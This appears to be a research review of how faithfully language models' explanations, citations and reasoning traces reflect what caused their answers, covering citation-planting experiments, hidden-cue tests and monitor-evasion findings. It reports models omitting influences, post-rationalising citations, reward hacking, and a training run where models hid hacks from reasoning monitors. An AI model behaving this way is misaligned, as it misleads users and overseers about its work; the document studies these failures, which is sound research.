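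The score is the model's confidence in its original answer minus its confidence in that same answer when the contrary statement is included in the input. FaithLM then shows a language model the earlier explanations and their scores and asks for a better one, repeating this until the answer flips or it reaches a limit. Across three datasets and several models, this raised the scores and brought the explanations closer to human-written ones.

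The method can test facts that don't appear in the question, which deletion can't do. But a changed answer may show only that the model follows its input. For example, the model that guesses from the colour red and then cites the hydrant fact may well change its answer if its input states that people can't use hydrants to fight fires. Its explanation would then pass the test, even though the original answer didn't depend on the hydrant fact and the explanation was a post-hoc rationalisation.

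Chuang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the score is a sound measure of faithfulness, but they define faithfulness as a shift in the prediction when something contradicts the explanation, so they assume the step in doubt. An explanation that merely restates the answer could also score well, since contradicting it tells the model that its answer is wrong. Repeatedly revising explanations to raise the score might encourage such restatements.

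An unchanged answer is ambiguous too. A strong model may reject the claim about magnets because it knows the physics, and that same knowledge may have produced its original answer.

### Does the explanation determine the answer?

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, extended sufficiency from highlighted words to free text. An explanation is sufficient in their sense if other inputs that fit it would lead the model to the same output. Their test, called SCSuff, works as follows:

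1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The model receives the explanation and writes other inputs that could have the same explanation.
3. The model answers each of these new inputs.
4. The researchers compare the new answers with the original one. The closer they are, the more sufficient the explanation.

Suppose a model answers "firefighting" and explains that the object is red and stands on a pavement. A post box or a telephone box could also fit that description, but the answer would be different, so the explanation is insufficient. "It is a fire hydrant" should be a much better explanation. If the model then fails on a yellow hydrant, colour also affected its answer.

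Nguyen and colleagues prove that, unless an explanation completely determines the model's output, it can be sufficient for one range of inputs and insufficient for another. In a city where hydrants are the only red objects on the pavement, "it is red and stands on the pavement" would be enough to identify a hydrant. The test must therefore specify which inputs count. If the model writes the inputs, they reflect what Nguyen and colleagues call its own beliefs about possible inputs, and the researchers regard this as a favourable setting for the model.

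Even so, they found that explanations were generally insufficient. Sufficiency was only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy, so better models didn't reliably give more complete reasons. SCSuff's results agreed with targeted tests of known influences where such tests were possible.

The test is also weak because it relies on the model's own examples. A model that associates hydrants with red may write only about red hydrants, and the test would then miss its dependence on colour. An explanation may also be sufficient for the answer but play no part in producing it. A low score is more informative, because it shows that the model gives different answers to inputs it wrote to fit the same explanation.

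A simpler check is whether the explanation supports the answer at all. Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, measured how strongly explanations support or oppose the predictions they accompany. More than 62% of the explanations from language models did not support the predictions.

### Estimating the influence of each passage

In retrieval-augmented generation, the units to remove are whole passages or sentences. The simplest method, called leave-one-out, removes each one in turn and measures how much less likely the model's statement becomes. This method fails when two passages contain the same fact.

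ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) instead removes many random combinations of passages. It then fits a linear model that weights each passage by its contribution to the statement's likelihood and sets many of the weights to zero. In the earlier example, removing sentence B lowers confidence by 0.03 when D is present and by 0.58 when D is absent, an average of 0.305. The average for D is 0.295. Averaging over combinations therefore splits the credit between the two sentences, whereas leave-one-out gives both almost none.

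Yuan and colleagues observed this splitting in practice. When a fact had copies, the recorded passage received about a third of the credit it would otherwise have had, and its average rank among the passages fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together received about as much credit as a single passage normally would. A developer who checked only the highest-ranked passages could therefore miss the fact that mattered most.

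Abbas and colleagues summarise later methods that vary this idea. AttriBoT makes leave-one-out faster, and ARC-JSD measures how much the model's output probabilities shift when a sentence is removed. SelfCite trains models to choose better citations by rewarding necessity and sufficiency.

Methods that remove passages are poor at detecting answers from memory. Abbas and colleagues compared them with the results of their altered-fact test, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 on the six models. ContextCite, tested on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.507. Removing a passage doesn't create a conflict between the passage and the model's memory, so the model can often give the same answer with or without it.

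The best methods, which averaged 0.79, compared the model's predictions with and without all the passages at the point where it wrote the disputed number. But they mainly detect whether the model could have produced the number without the passages. On Qwen2.5-7B, one of them scored 0.812 for claims the model couldn't have produced without them and 0.651 for claims it could, where the source is most in doubt.

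## Are citations attached after the answer is settled?

Removing or altering passages can show whether an answer depends on them. Even when it does, a citation can identify the wrong passage as the source of a statement.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025, the published version of their 2024 paper) counts a citation as *faithful* only if the cited document was retrieved for the model, supports the claim and causally influenced it. The claim is the full proposition behind the cited words. For example, a model may attach its citation to the words "Carl Weathers" when the claim is that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in "Rocky".

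Readers can't check the causal condition, because a model that read the capital of Germany in a document and one that recalled it can give the same sentence with the same citation. A reader can catch post-rationalisation only if the model chooses a poor citation, such as a document about Berlin's nightlife that it cites because it contains the word "Berlin".

### Adding sources after writing

Some systems write the answer first and then search for sources. Wallat and colleagues call the resulting citations unfaithful by design. In the simplest version, the model answers from memory, and a search component then looks for documents that support the answer. Those documents cannot have influenced the answer, because the model wrote it before the search.

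In another version, the model reads retrieved documents and writes an answer without citations, and a separate search then finds sources for it. This search may return a document that the model used, and the citation would then meet all three conditions by luck, but the system cannot identify which of its citations those are.

A model that cites as it writes may or may not cite faithfully. It usually writes each statement before the citation, so it can still choose a passage to match what it has already written.

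### The planting experiment

Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents and cite them. Its procedure is to predict which documents are relevant and which it should cite, write an answer without citations, and then write one with them. The researchers used 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer, and gave the model five passages for each. The experiment works as follows:

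1. The model answers a question with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in "Rocky", it answers "Carl Weathers" and cites passages 1 and 2.
2. The researchers append the cited phrase to another passage, which doesn't support the claim.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for the same phrase.

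In this example, the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about President Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer but cited the Nixon passage alongside the two original ones. If the answer stays the same, adding irrelevant material shouldn't change a faithful model's citations.

| Passage that received the phrase | Cases | Phrase reappeared in the new answer | Model cited the altered passage | Rate |
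|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Passage the model judged relevant but didn't cite | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Passage the model cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues calculated these rates only from cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the second answer, because a citation for a new statement can't be compared with one for the original. If the model never cited the altered passage in the excluded cases, the rates for all cases would be 9%, 39% and 35%.

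They also checked whether the altered passages contained the claim. When the model had only the altered passage, it reproduced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with at least 30% when it had the passages it originally cited. Most of the altered passages therefore don't seem to have supplied the answer. But the second figure is also low, perhaps because the model's wording varies from run to run or because some of the original citations were unfaithful.

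The paper's conclusion that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness goes further than its experiment supports. The 57% is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation, and the model's original citations to passages 1 and 2 may have been faithful. Abbas and colleagues also point out that the highest figure comes from a condition designed to provoke the behaviour, so it doesn't estimate how common the behaviour is.

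### A repetition with a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment in September 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open-weight model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in "The Dark Knight" and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

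Their main improvement is a control that leaves out the planted phrase but keeps any other change to the input:

Attributable rate = P(cites the passage, with the phrase planted) − P(cites the passage, without the phrase)

Here P is the share of cases in which the model cites the passage. The second term depends on which passage receives the phrase:

- **A retrieved passage that the model didn't cite.** The control rate is zero. Removing the phrase restores the original input, and the researchers had set the model to give the same output for the same input. That output didn't cite this passage for this claim.
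- **A random passage from another question.** The researchers had to measure this rate. Models cited the out-of-place passage without a planted phrase in 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%.
- **A passage the model cited for another sentence.** The control rate is 100% if a citation anywhere in the answer counts, because the researchers chose passages that the answer already cited.

The raw rates for passages already cited elsewhere were 79% to 90%, but they aren't evidence of widespread post-rationalisation, because most of these passages just kept a citation they already had. Subtracting the control gives −10.4 to −21.1 percentage points, so the models cited these passages less often after the change. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the claim they had taken the phrase from, the attributable rates were 10.6% to 19.7%. Wallat and colleagues' 55% doesn't seem to have the same flaw,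 because they looked for citations of the same phrase.

### Training for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. The training mainly rewarded final answers that matched a reference answer. The table shows the attributable rates, in percent, for retrieved passages that the model hadn't cited.

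| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents improved significantly on the original model. R-Search was worse on all four sets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth. This is unsurprising, since an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still gets its full reward.

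The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. On Natural Questions, it would probably have detected a halving of the rate by training, but it could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter. On RAGTruth, the original rate was only 2.9%, so no improvement could have reached 7 points. The study also gave every model the same five passages and turned off the agents' own searches, so training might affect citations differently when an agent chooses its own evidence.

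RAGTruth consists of web text, while the other three sets are based on Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell whether this difference explains RAGTruth's lower rates, because its answers are also longer. Either way, a rate measured on one collection may not hold for the same model on another.

### Why the two studies' rates differ

On Natural Questions, which both studies used, the rates for random passages are close, at 12% for Command R+ and 10.8% for Qwen, but the rates for uncited passages are 57% for Command R+ and 14.0% for Qwen. Model size may explain part of this gap, but the studies' methods also differ in several ways.

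| | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 104 billion parameters | About 7 billion parameters |
| Citations allowed | Several per statement, about three on average | Exactly one per sentence |
| Planted phrase | Words that the model had marked as cited | The four consecutive words with the most characters |
| Uncited passages used | Those the model had judged relevant | Any retrieved passage |
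| Cases counted | Those in which the phrase reappeared | All |

The number of citations allowed probably matters a lot. Command R+ could cite the altered passage and keep its original citations, whereas Qwen had to drop a good citation to cite it. A moved citation is therefore a more serious error than an added one, and unsurprisingly happens less often.

Khan and Bhuyan object to counting only the cases in which the phrase reappeared. Even with nothing planted, the four words came back in 60% to 74% of answers because the model had originally written them, so their reappearance doesn't show that the planting had an effect. Wallat and colleagues required the phrase to reappear so that they could compare citations for the same statement, not to show that the planting had an effect. Khan and Bhuyan made that comparison by finding the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original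 claim, which let them keep every case.

### What a moved citation establishes

A citation that follows planted words shows that the model chooses citations at least partly by matching words, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. In the Heath Ledger case, the model may have read the answer in the passage about Ledger both times, and cited the cartoon summary the second time because of its wording. The second citation is wrong, but the first may have been faithful.

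In ordinary use, matching words will often lead a model to the right passage, because the passage that states the answer tends to have the most similar wording. The planting experiment breaks the link between similar wording and the right passage, so its rates measure how easily citations can be diverted. The share of unfaithful citations in normal answers could be higher or lower. Khan and Bhuyan therefore claim more than the experiment shows when they say that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful.

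A citation that stays in place doesn't establish faithfulness either. A model could recall the answer, ignore the planted phrase, and cite a supporting passage it never used.

Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading. They had told the model to answer only from the numbered passages, and after the planting, the altered passage did contain the model's words. The model might have cited that passage because it was following the instructions, though clumsily. The researchers didn't check the flagged cases by hand to see how often this reading fits.

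Abbas and colleagues altered facts in the passages, which gives better evidence of where an answer came from. In their four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims that came from memory still had citations, about the same as for claims taken from the passages. The presence of a citation is therefore almost no evidence that the model used its sources. In one case, the altered passages gave 1866 as the date for the Seljuk Empire, but Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that the empire began in 1037 and still cited two of the passages.

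The two tests detect different errors. If a model takes its answer from one passage but cites another, altering the fact in every passage won't reveal the wrong citation, because the answer did come from the passages. A planted phrase might reveal it, but can't show whether the model answered from memory. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) instead studies how a model produces citations internally.

Abbas and colleagues also used entailment classifiers to try to identify claims made from memory, but the classifiers did no better than chance. They attribute this to post-rationalisation, since a model that answers from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer. That argument holds for ordinary passages, but the passages in this experiment contained false numbers. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the passages cited for claims from memory contained the number in the claim, so a good checker should have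 rejected those citations. The classifiers therefore did poorly partly because they failed to detect changed numbers.

### Does an unfaithful citation harm a reader who checks it?

Researchers disagree about what citations are for. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative sources, which support a statement, from contributive sources, which caused the model to produce it. A corroborative source supports the statement whichever model wrote it, but whether a source is contributive depends on the particular model. The paper defined contributive attribution for training data, and *ContextCite* (2024) applied the idea to passages in the model's input.

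In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) judge citations by support and coverage, and recommend adding them after drafting for most high-stakes uses. They compared four methods that cite while writing with four that add citations afterwards, using four datasets and mostly the same small Llama model. Human raters found that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of answers when the system added citations afterwards, compared with 69% when it cited while writing. Citations that were fabricated or came from outside the reference collection were also slightly less common when added afterwards (37%, compared with 41%). Citing while writing did better at checking individual claims, with 94% correctness on one fact-checking dataset, but it covered only 27% of the relevant sources there.

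These results don't contradict those of Wallat and colleagues, because Saxena and colleagues didn't measure whether the sources influenced the answers. A system can give readers better evidence while revealing less about how it reached its answer.

A citation is correct but unfaithful when the passage agrees with the claim but didn't produce it. Such a citation seems harmless to a reader who opens the source and finds that it names Berlin as Germany's capital. Abbas and colleagues write that the passage lacks confirmatory power, but they confuse evidence of how the model reached its answer with evidence that the answer is true.

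An ordinary check of support should catch the unfaithful citation in Khan and Bhuyan's experiment. A reader who opens the cartoon summary will find a Batman plot that breaks off with "Heath Ledger plays the", and nothing about the film, so the citation is incorrect as well as unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan argue that post-rationalisation defeats a careful reader's check because the reader finds the wording of the claim in the passage and feels reassured, but their experiment doesn't show this.

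The greater concern is not the single claim but the documents the model leaves out. If a model recalls an answer and then looks for support, it may cite the one document that agrees and ignore three that contradict it. A reader who checks the citation will find it correct and never learn of the conflict. A model that relies on the documents can also be selective, but one that starts from memory will favour documents that match the answer it recalled.

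Unfaithful citations can also mislead people about how the system will behave later. Suppose a company's assistant gives the correct refund period and cites the current policy, but it recalled the period from training. An employee who checks the citation will reasonably expect the answer to change when the company updates the policy, but it may not.

Faithful citations are also more useful for finding the cause of an error. *ContextCite* points out that if a model misreads a passage, a search for supporting sources may find nothing, while a contributive method would identify the misread passage.

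Wallat and colleagues worry most about misplaced trust, especially among people vulnerable to misinformation. They didn't test this on users and acknowledge that the effect of misleading citations on trust still needs evidence. They propose that a model answering from memory either leave out the citation or cite "model memory" as the source.

### Labelling answers from memory

To add such a label, a system has to identify which claims came from memory. Abbas and colleagues tested whether their best detector was accurate enough to do this, and at most 45% of its flags were correct, however many claims it flagged. If a missed claim is *c* times as harmful as a false flag, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of correct flags exceeds 1/(1 + *c*).

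When both errors are equally harmful, this threshold is 50%, which the detector never reached. When a missed claim is three times as harmful as the other error, the threshold falls to 25%. Flagging then reduced the total harm by 32% for the largest Qwen model, but by less than 8% for each of the other five models.

### Training models to cite what they used

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, trained a model to choose better citations by measuring how the cited sentences affect its own output. Their reward adds two quantities, where p is the probability that the model writes the statement:

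- The drop when the cited sentences are missing: log p(all text) − log p(all text except the cited sentences)
- The amount retained when only they remain: log p(cited sentences only) − log p(all text)

The terms for the full text cancel, which leaves:

Reward = log p(cited sentences only) − log p(all text except the cited sentences)

Suppose the probability is 0.8 with only the cited sentences and 0.2 without them. The reward is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If the model cites useless sentences, and the probability is 0.2 with only those sentences and 0.8 without them, the reward is −1.39.

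The model proposes up to ten sets of citations for each statement, and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. Chuang and colleagues then trained the model on about 2,000 document-question pairs to prefer these citations to its original ones. Citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.9 after training, and to 79.1 when the program also picked the best of several proposals from the trained model.

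In an early version of the training, the improved citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals, so the model learned the shortcut of citing more text, and its F1 on HotpotQA questions fell from 64.1 to 60.5. The researchers fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the original citations, so that length no longer distinguished the improved ones. F1 then rose to 71.5.

The reward measures influence, but the benchmark used GPT-4o to judge whether the cited sentences supported each statement. The higher scores therefore show that the citations became more correct, and only suggest that they became more faithful. The reward also has little effect when the model can already answer from memory. If the answer's probability is 0.8 with or without the cited sentences, the reward is zero, and it will be close to zero for any other citation too. Training then does little to push the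 model toward citing the source it used or leaving the citation out. Abbas and colleagues found that the two quantities in this reward did poorly at telling apart claims made from memory and claims based on passages, with average scores of 0.594 and 0.674, where 0.5 is guessing.

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds a test of this kind into reinforcement learning for research agents. The goal is to prevent "tool-call hacking", in which an agent runs searches to earn its reward but doesn't use the results. After each search, the agent must declare whether the results were helpful and cite the ones it will use. The training program then degrades the cited evidence and measures how much less likely the agent is to call it helpful. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the agent earns a reward of 0.6.

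Ma and colleagues report that the method reduced tool-call hacking and performed well on several datasets. But this reward depends on the agent's verdict about the evidence, so an agent could learn to recognise damaged text and call it unhelpful while still answering from memory. A separate reward for agreement between the final answer and the evidence doesn't rule this out, because an answer from memory can also agree with the evidence.

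Other training rewards correct citations without testing whether the cited sources influenced the answer. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a research agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent is rewarded when its citations point to real search results and when an LLM judge finds that those results are relevant and support the claim. A post-rationalised citation, added after the answer was settled, can still earn the full reward.

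Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting experiment during training, by planting a phrase from the model's answer in an uncited passage and penalising the model if its citation moves to that passage. They haven't tried this. Since they always put the phrase at the end of the passage, a model might learn to ignore stray words there but still choose citations by matching words elsewhere in the passage.

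## Do models state what influenced them?

The planting experiment tests how a model chooses its citations. A related experiment adds something that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. For example, a model might change its answer because of a remark from the user, but explain the new answer by describing the picture, without mentioning the remark.

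### The hidden-influence test

The best-known version of this test comes from Turpin and colleagues (2023). A hydrant version works as follows:

1. Show the model the photograph and ask what people can use the red object for, with "fighting fires" and "posting letters" among the choices. The model chooses "fighting fires".
2. Ask again in a new session, with a cue added: "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is posting letters."
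3. Keep the question only if the model switches to the answer that the cue favours.
4. Check whether the explanation of the new answer mentions the professor's opinion.
5. Repeat this for many questions, and divide the number of explanations that mention the cue by the number of switches.

In an invented example, a model switches to a wrong answer on 60 of 200 questions when a cue is added, and it mentions the cue in 15 of those 60 explanations. Its disclosure rate is 15/60, or 25%. But models sometimes change their answers from run to run even without a cue. If asking the questions again without the cue also produces 10 switches to the same wrong answers, about 10 of the 60 switches were probably due to chance, and the model had no influence to disclose in those cases. The rate for the other 50 would be 15/50, or 30%.

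The test also misses some influence. If the professor favours "fighting fires", the model may rely on that opinion without changing its answer, so the question is excluded at step 3.

Turpin and colleagues found that cues could bias a model's answers without the model mentioning them in its explanations. Other researchers have since hidden hints in metadata and visual patterns. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models that reason at length before answering, and found that they don't always disclose what influenced their answers.

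### People do this too

Psychologists ran such experiments on people long before anyone tested a language model. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons.

In choice-blindness experiments, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced in 2005, people choose which of two photographed faces they find more attractive. The experimenter then secretly hands them the other photograph and asks why they chose it. Most people don't notice the swap and explain a choice they never made, sometimes by naming a feature that only the face they rejected has.

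These experiments show that people can explain a choice sincerely and fluently and still be wrong about what caused it. They don't show that models produce such explanations in the same way. Models are also easier to test than people, because an experimenter can give a model the same question with and without the cue, and the first attempt doesn't affect the second. The stockings experiment shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not which of them would have chosen differently if the stockings had been in another order.

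### Hints in medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", where B was wrong.

| Model | Right without a hint | Chose the hinted wrong answer | Switched to it | Mentioned the hint |
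|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | 72% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 77% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | 82% | Almost never |

The wrong hints lowered the models' accuracy to between 15% and 27%. Claude followed the hints about as often as the other models, so mentioning a hint didn't protect it from being misled.

Claude's 51% covers every question with a wrong hint, including the 23 on which Claude didn't switch, so it differs somewhat from the disclosure rate defined above. On some of those 23, Claude may have mentioned the hint to reject it. Depending on how many of the mentions were on those questions, Claude disclosed the hint in 36% to 66% of the 77 switches. A program searched for the mentions using set phrases, so it may have missed subtle ones.

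The hint was also unusually blunt. A user who writes that B is the correct answer may seem to know the official answer, and Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that models trained to follow instructions might be expected to comply. That makes the switch less surprising, but the explanation would still mislead a doctor, since it gives clinical reasons for a diagnosis that the model adopted because the user said it was correct.

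The same study had models quote the words of the question behind each step of their reasoning, then hid those words. The answer changed for only about 10% of steps. Afolabi and colleagues see this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness, partly because hiding words corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. But the correction rate is based on only the 8 to 14 questions each model first got wrong, and overall accuracy fell slightly. An exam question can also contain several symptoms that point to the same diagnosis, so the model may not need any particular one.

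### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

Few users write "the correct answer is option B" above their question, so results with planted hints may not carry over to ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for influences that nobody had planted. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with each question in a separate session. They chose X and Y with different values, so answering "no" to both questions was contradictory.

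In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it correctly answered "no", with the explanation that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered "no", this time with the explanation that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered "no" to the first in 99% of attempts and to the second in 63%. Either explanation might seem acceptable on its own, but the model applied a different standard in each.

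The dataset has 4,834 pairs of questions, about such things as the release dates of films and the lengths of books. Each model answered each question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all the questions of that type, the model's answers leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points from an even split.
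- The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that leaning.

The last two conditions connect the contradiction to a general bias that the model never mentions. The stockings experiment uses similar logic, since its evidence for the hidden influence also comes from a pattern across many choices.

Among 15 leading models of the time, GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, had a rate of 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning allowance had only two such pairs, or 0.04%. A much longer allowance raised Sonnet's rate slightly. Sonnet often declined to answer for lack of information when the allowance was short, but sometimes invented reasons for a "yes" or a "no" when it was long.

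The lowest contradiction rates are hard to interpret. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their questions are still ambiguous, which is more than enough to account for every contradiction by the best models, but not for GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13.49%.

Another possible explanation is that the wording of a question affects which facts a model recalls. If a model recalls one release date when asked whether a film came out earlier and another when asked whether it came out later, each answer may follow from the date it recalled. The model's stated reasoning would then be faithful in both cases, but mistaken in one. In the typical model with enough unfaithful pairs to analyse, about half the pairs used different facts but the same argument, so differences in recall could explain many of them. Arcuschin and colleagues think this unlikely, because the facts changed in the direction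 that suited the model's bias. Differences in recall also can't explain the 18% of pairs in which the model kept the same facts but changed its argument, as Gemini did with the salt flat.

They also found undisclosed shortcuts in mathematics. One problem from the Putnam, a hard university competition, is to find every positive whole number *n* for which 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards, though its reasoning contains no such examination, and gave the right answer, *n* = 1. For all three developers tested, models that reason at length took such shortcuts less often than models that don't.

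In a separate session, Claude classified the same step as plainly invalid, which Arcuschin and colleagues take as a sign that it was aware of the error. But a model can recognise an error on review without having noticed it while writing. This kind of shortcut is also easier to catch than a hidden cue, because anyone who checks the proof will find the gap.

### Why the test has lost force

The hidden-influence test needs models that follow the cues. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "vanishing signal problem", in which better models ignore the cues and leave too few switched answers to score. The paper reports that Claude Opus 4 started to show signs of reliably ignoring the cues, and that Anthropic stopped using the measure with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations"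 of reasoning faithfulness.

In the hydrant version, suppose a newer model switches its answer on only 4 of the 200 questions and mentions the professor once. Its disclosure rate is 25%, the same as the older model's rate of 15 mentions in 60 switches. But its 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 70%, compared with 16% to 37% for the older model, and all four switches may be due to chance.

In the medical study, for example, Afolabi and colleagues tried a subtler cue besides the hints, three sample questions whose right answer was always B. Turpin and colleagues had found in 2023 that the position of answers could influence models, but the three models in the medical study chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases where it was wrong. None of their explanations mentioned position, though it had hardly any effect to report.

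The test still works for some cues, however. Claude 4.1 Opus, a later model than Claude Opus 4, still chose the hinted wrong answer 80% of the time. The wording of the cues may explain the difference, since a model can discount a professor's opinion and yet follow a flat statement that an answer is correct. This is a guess, because the two findings come from different models and different tests.

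Mayne and colleagues think tests based on reasoning errors, such as that of Arcuschin and colleagues, will also inevitably become uninformative as models improve. But the decline isn't steady. The rate of contradictory pairs was 1.84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning and 0.45% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two were about equally accurate.

A model that ignores the professor is harder to mislead, but the test then doesn't show whether it discloses the influences it does follow. The model may still guess "firefighting" from the colour red and give the hydrant fact as its reason. An alternative is to vary details already in the question, as Matton and colleagues did when they swapped the candidates' genders. Mayne and colleagues propose measuring how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers.

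### Incomplete or false?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that researchers have read too much into hidden-influence tests, because an explanation can leave out an influence and still be accurate in everything it includes. A reasoning trace is a compressed report, and the test measures only whether it includes one known cue. An accurate but incomplete trace can therefore fail, and a trace that mentions the cue can pass even when the cue didn't drive the answer. The paper also estimated how much of a hint's effect on the answer passed through the written reasoning, and found that the reasoning could carry the effect without naming the hint.

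Whether an omission is harmless depends on what else the explanation contains. Suppose the professor's opinion makes the model switch its answer from "fighting fires" to "posting letters", and the explanation leaves that opinion out. If the explanation is that the object has a slot for letters, it is false as well as incomplete, because the hydrant in the photograph has no slot. If the explanation is that post boxes are often red, it is true and may have contributed to the answer. But the object was just as red when the model answered "fighting fires", so its colour can't account for the switch.

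The omission matters more than the objection allows because, in every case the test keeps, the picture and question stayed the same and only the cue was added. Unless the model switched answers by chance, an explanation that leaves out the cue leaves out why the model gave this answer and not the other one. However, the model has no memory of its earlier answer, and the researchers asked it to explain its answer, not why the answer changed. People also leave out decisive conditions when they explain themselves, but usually because the listener already knows them, whereas a doctor reading a model's diagnosis may not know that somebody had typed a hint.

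The objection is strongest against the general claim that reasoning traces are worthless. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) makes a similar point about timing. It describes experiments that cut reasoning off after each sentence to find when the answer stopped changing. The paper treats any reasoning after that point as post-hoc, but notes that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. For example, a model that settles on "firefighting" because it recognised a hydrant, and only then writes "this is a hydrant", has described the cause correctly.

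An accurate but incomplete reasoning trace may be good enough for a student learning the subject, but for someone monitoring a model for misconduct, an omission can be as harmful as a falsehood. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are more useful for discounting bad answers than for certifying good ones. A bad argument in a trace gives the reader a reason to distrust the answer, but a trace without one may still omit something that influenced the answer.

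### When training penalises written reasoning

Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. These shortcuts are a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task as intended. For example, a model that has to write a working program might write one that passes the tests but doesn't otherwise work.

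The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training, three things changed:

- Words about hacking became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more frequent.
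- The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was probably growing. If hacks increased by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On that assumption, most of the 61% fall came from the model using fewer such words when it mentioned a hack, or talking less about hacking in traces where no hack took place.

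In a comparable Google run without access to the model's thoughts, the model kept talking about hacking roughly as much as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, since a model that had become practised at hacking might have stopped discussing it in both runs. However, the comparison involves only two training runs, and Google noticed the effect in an existing run instead of designing an experiment to test it. Dragan and Popa cited the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

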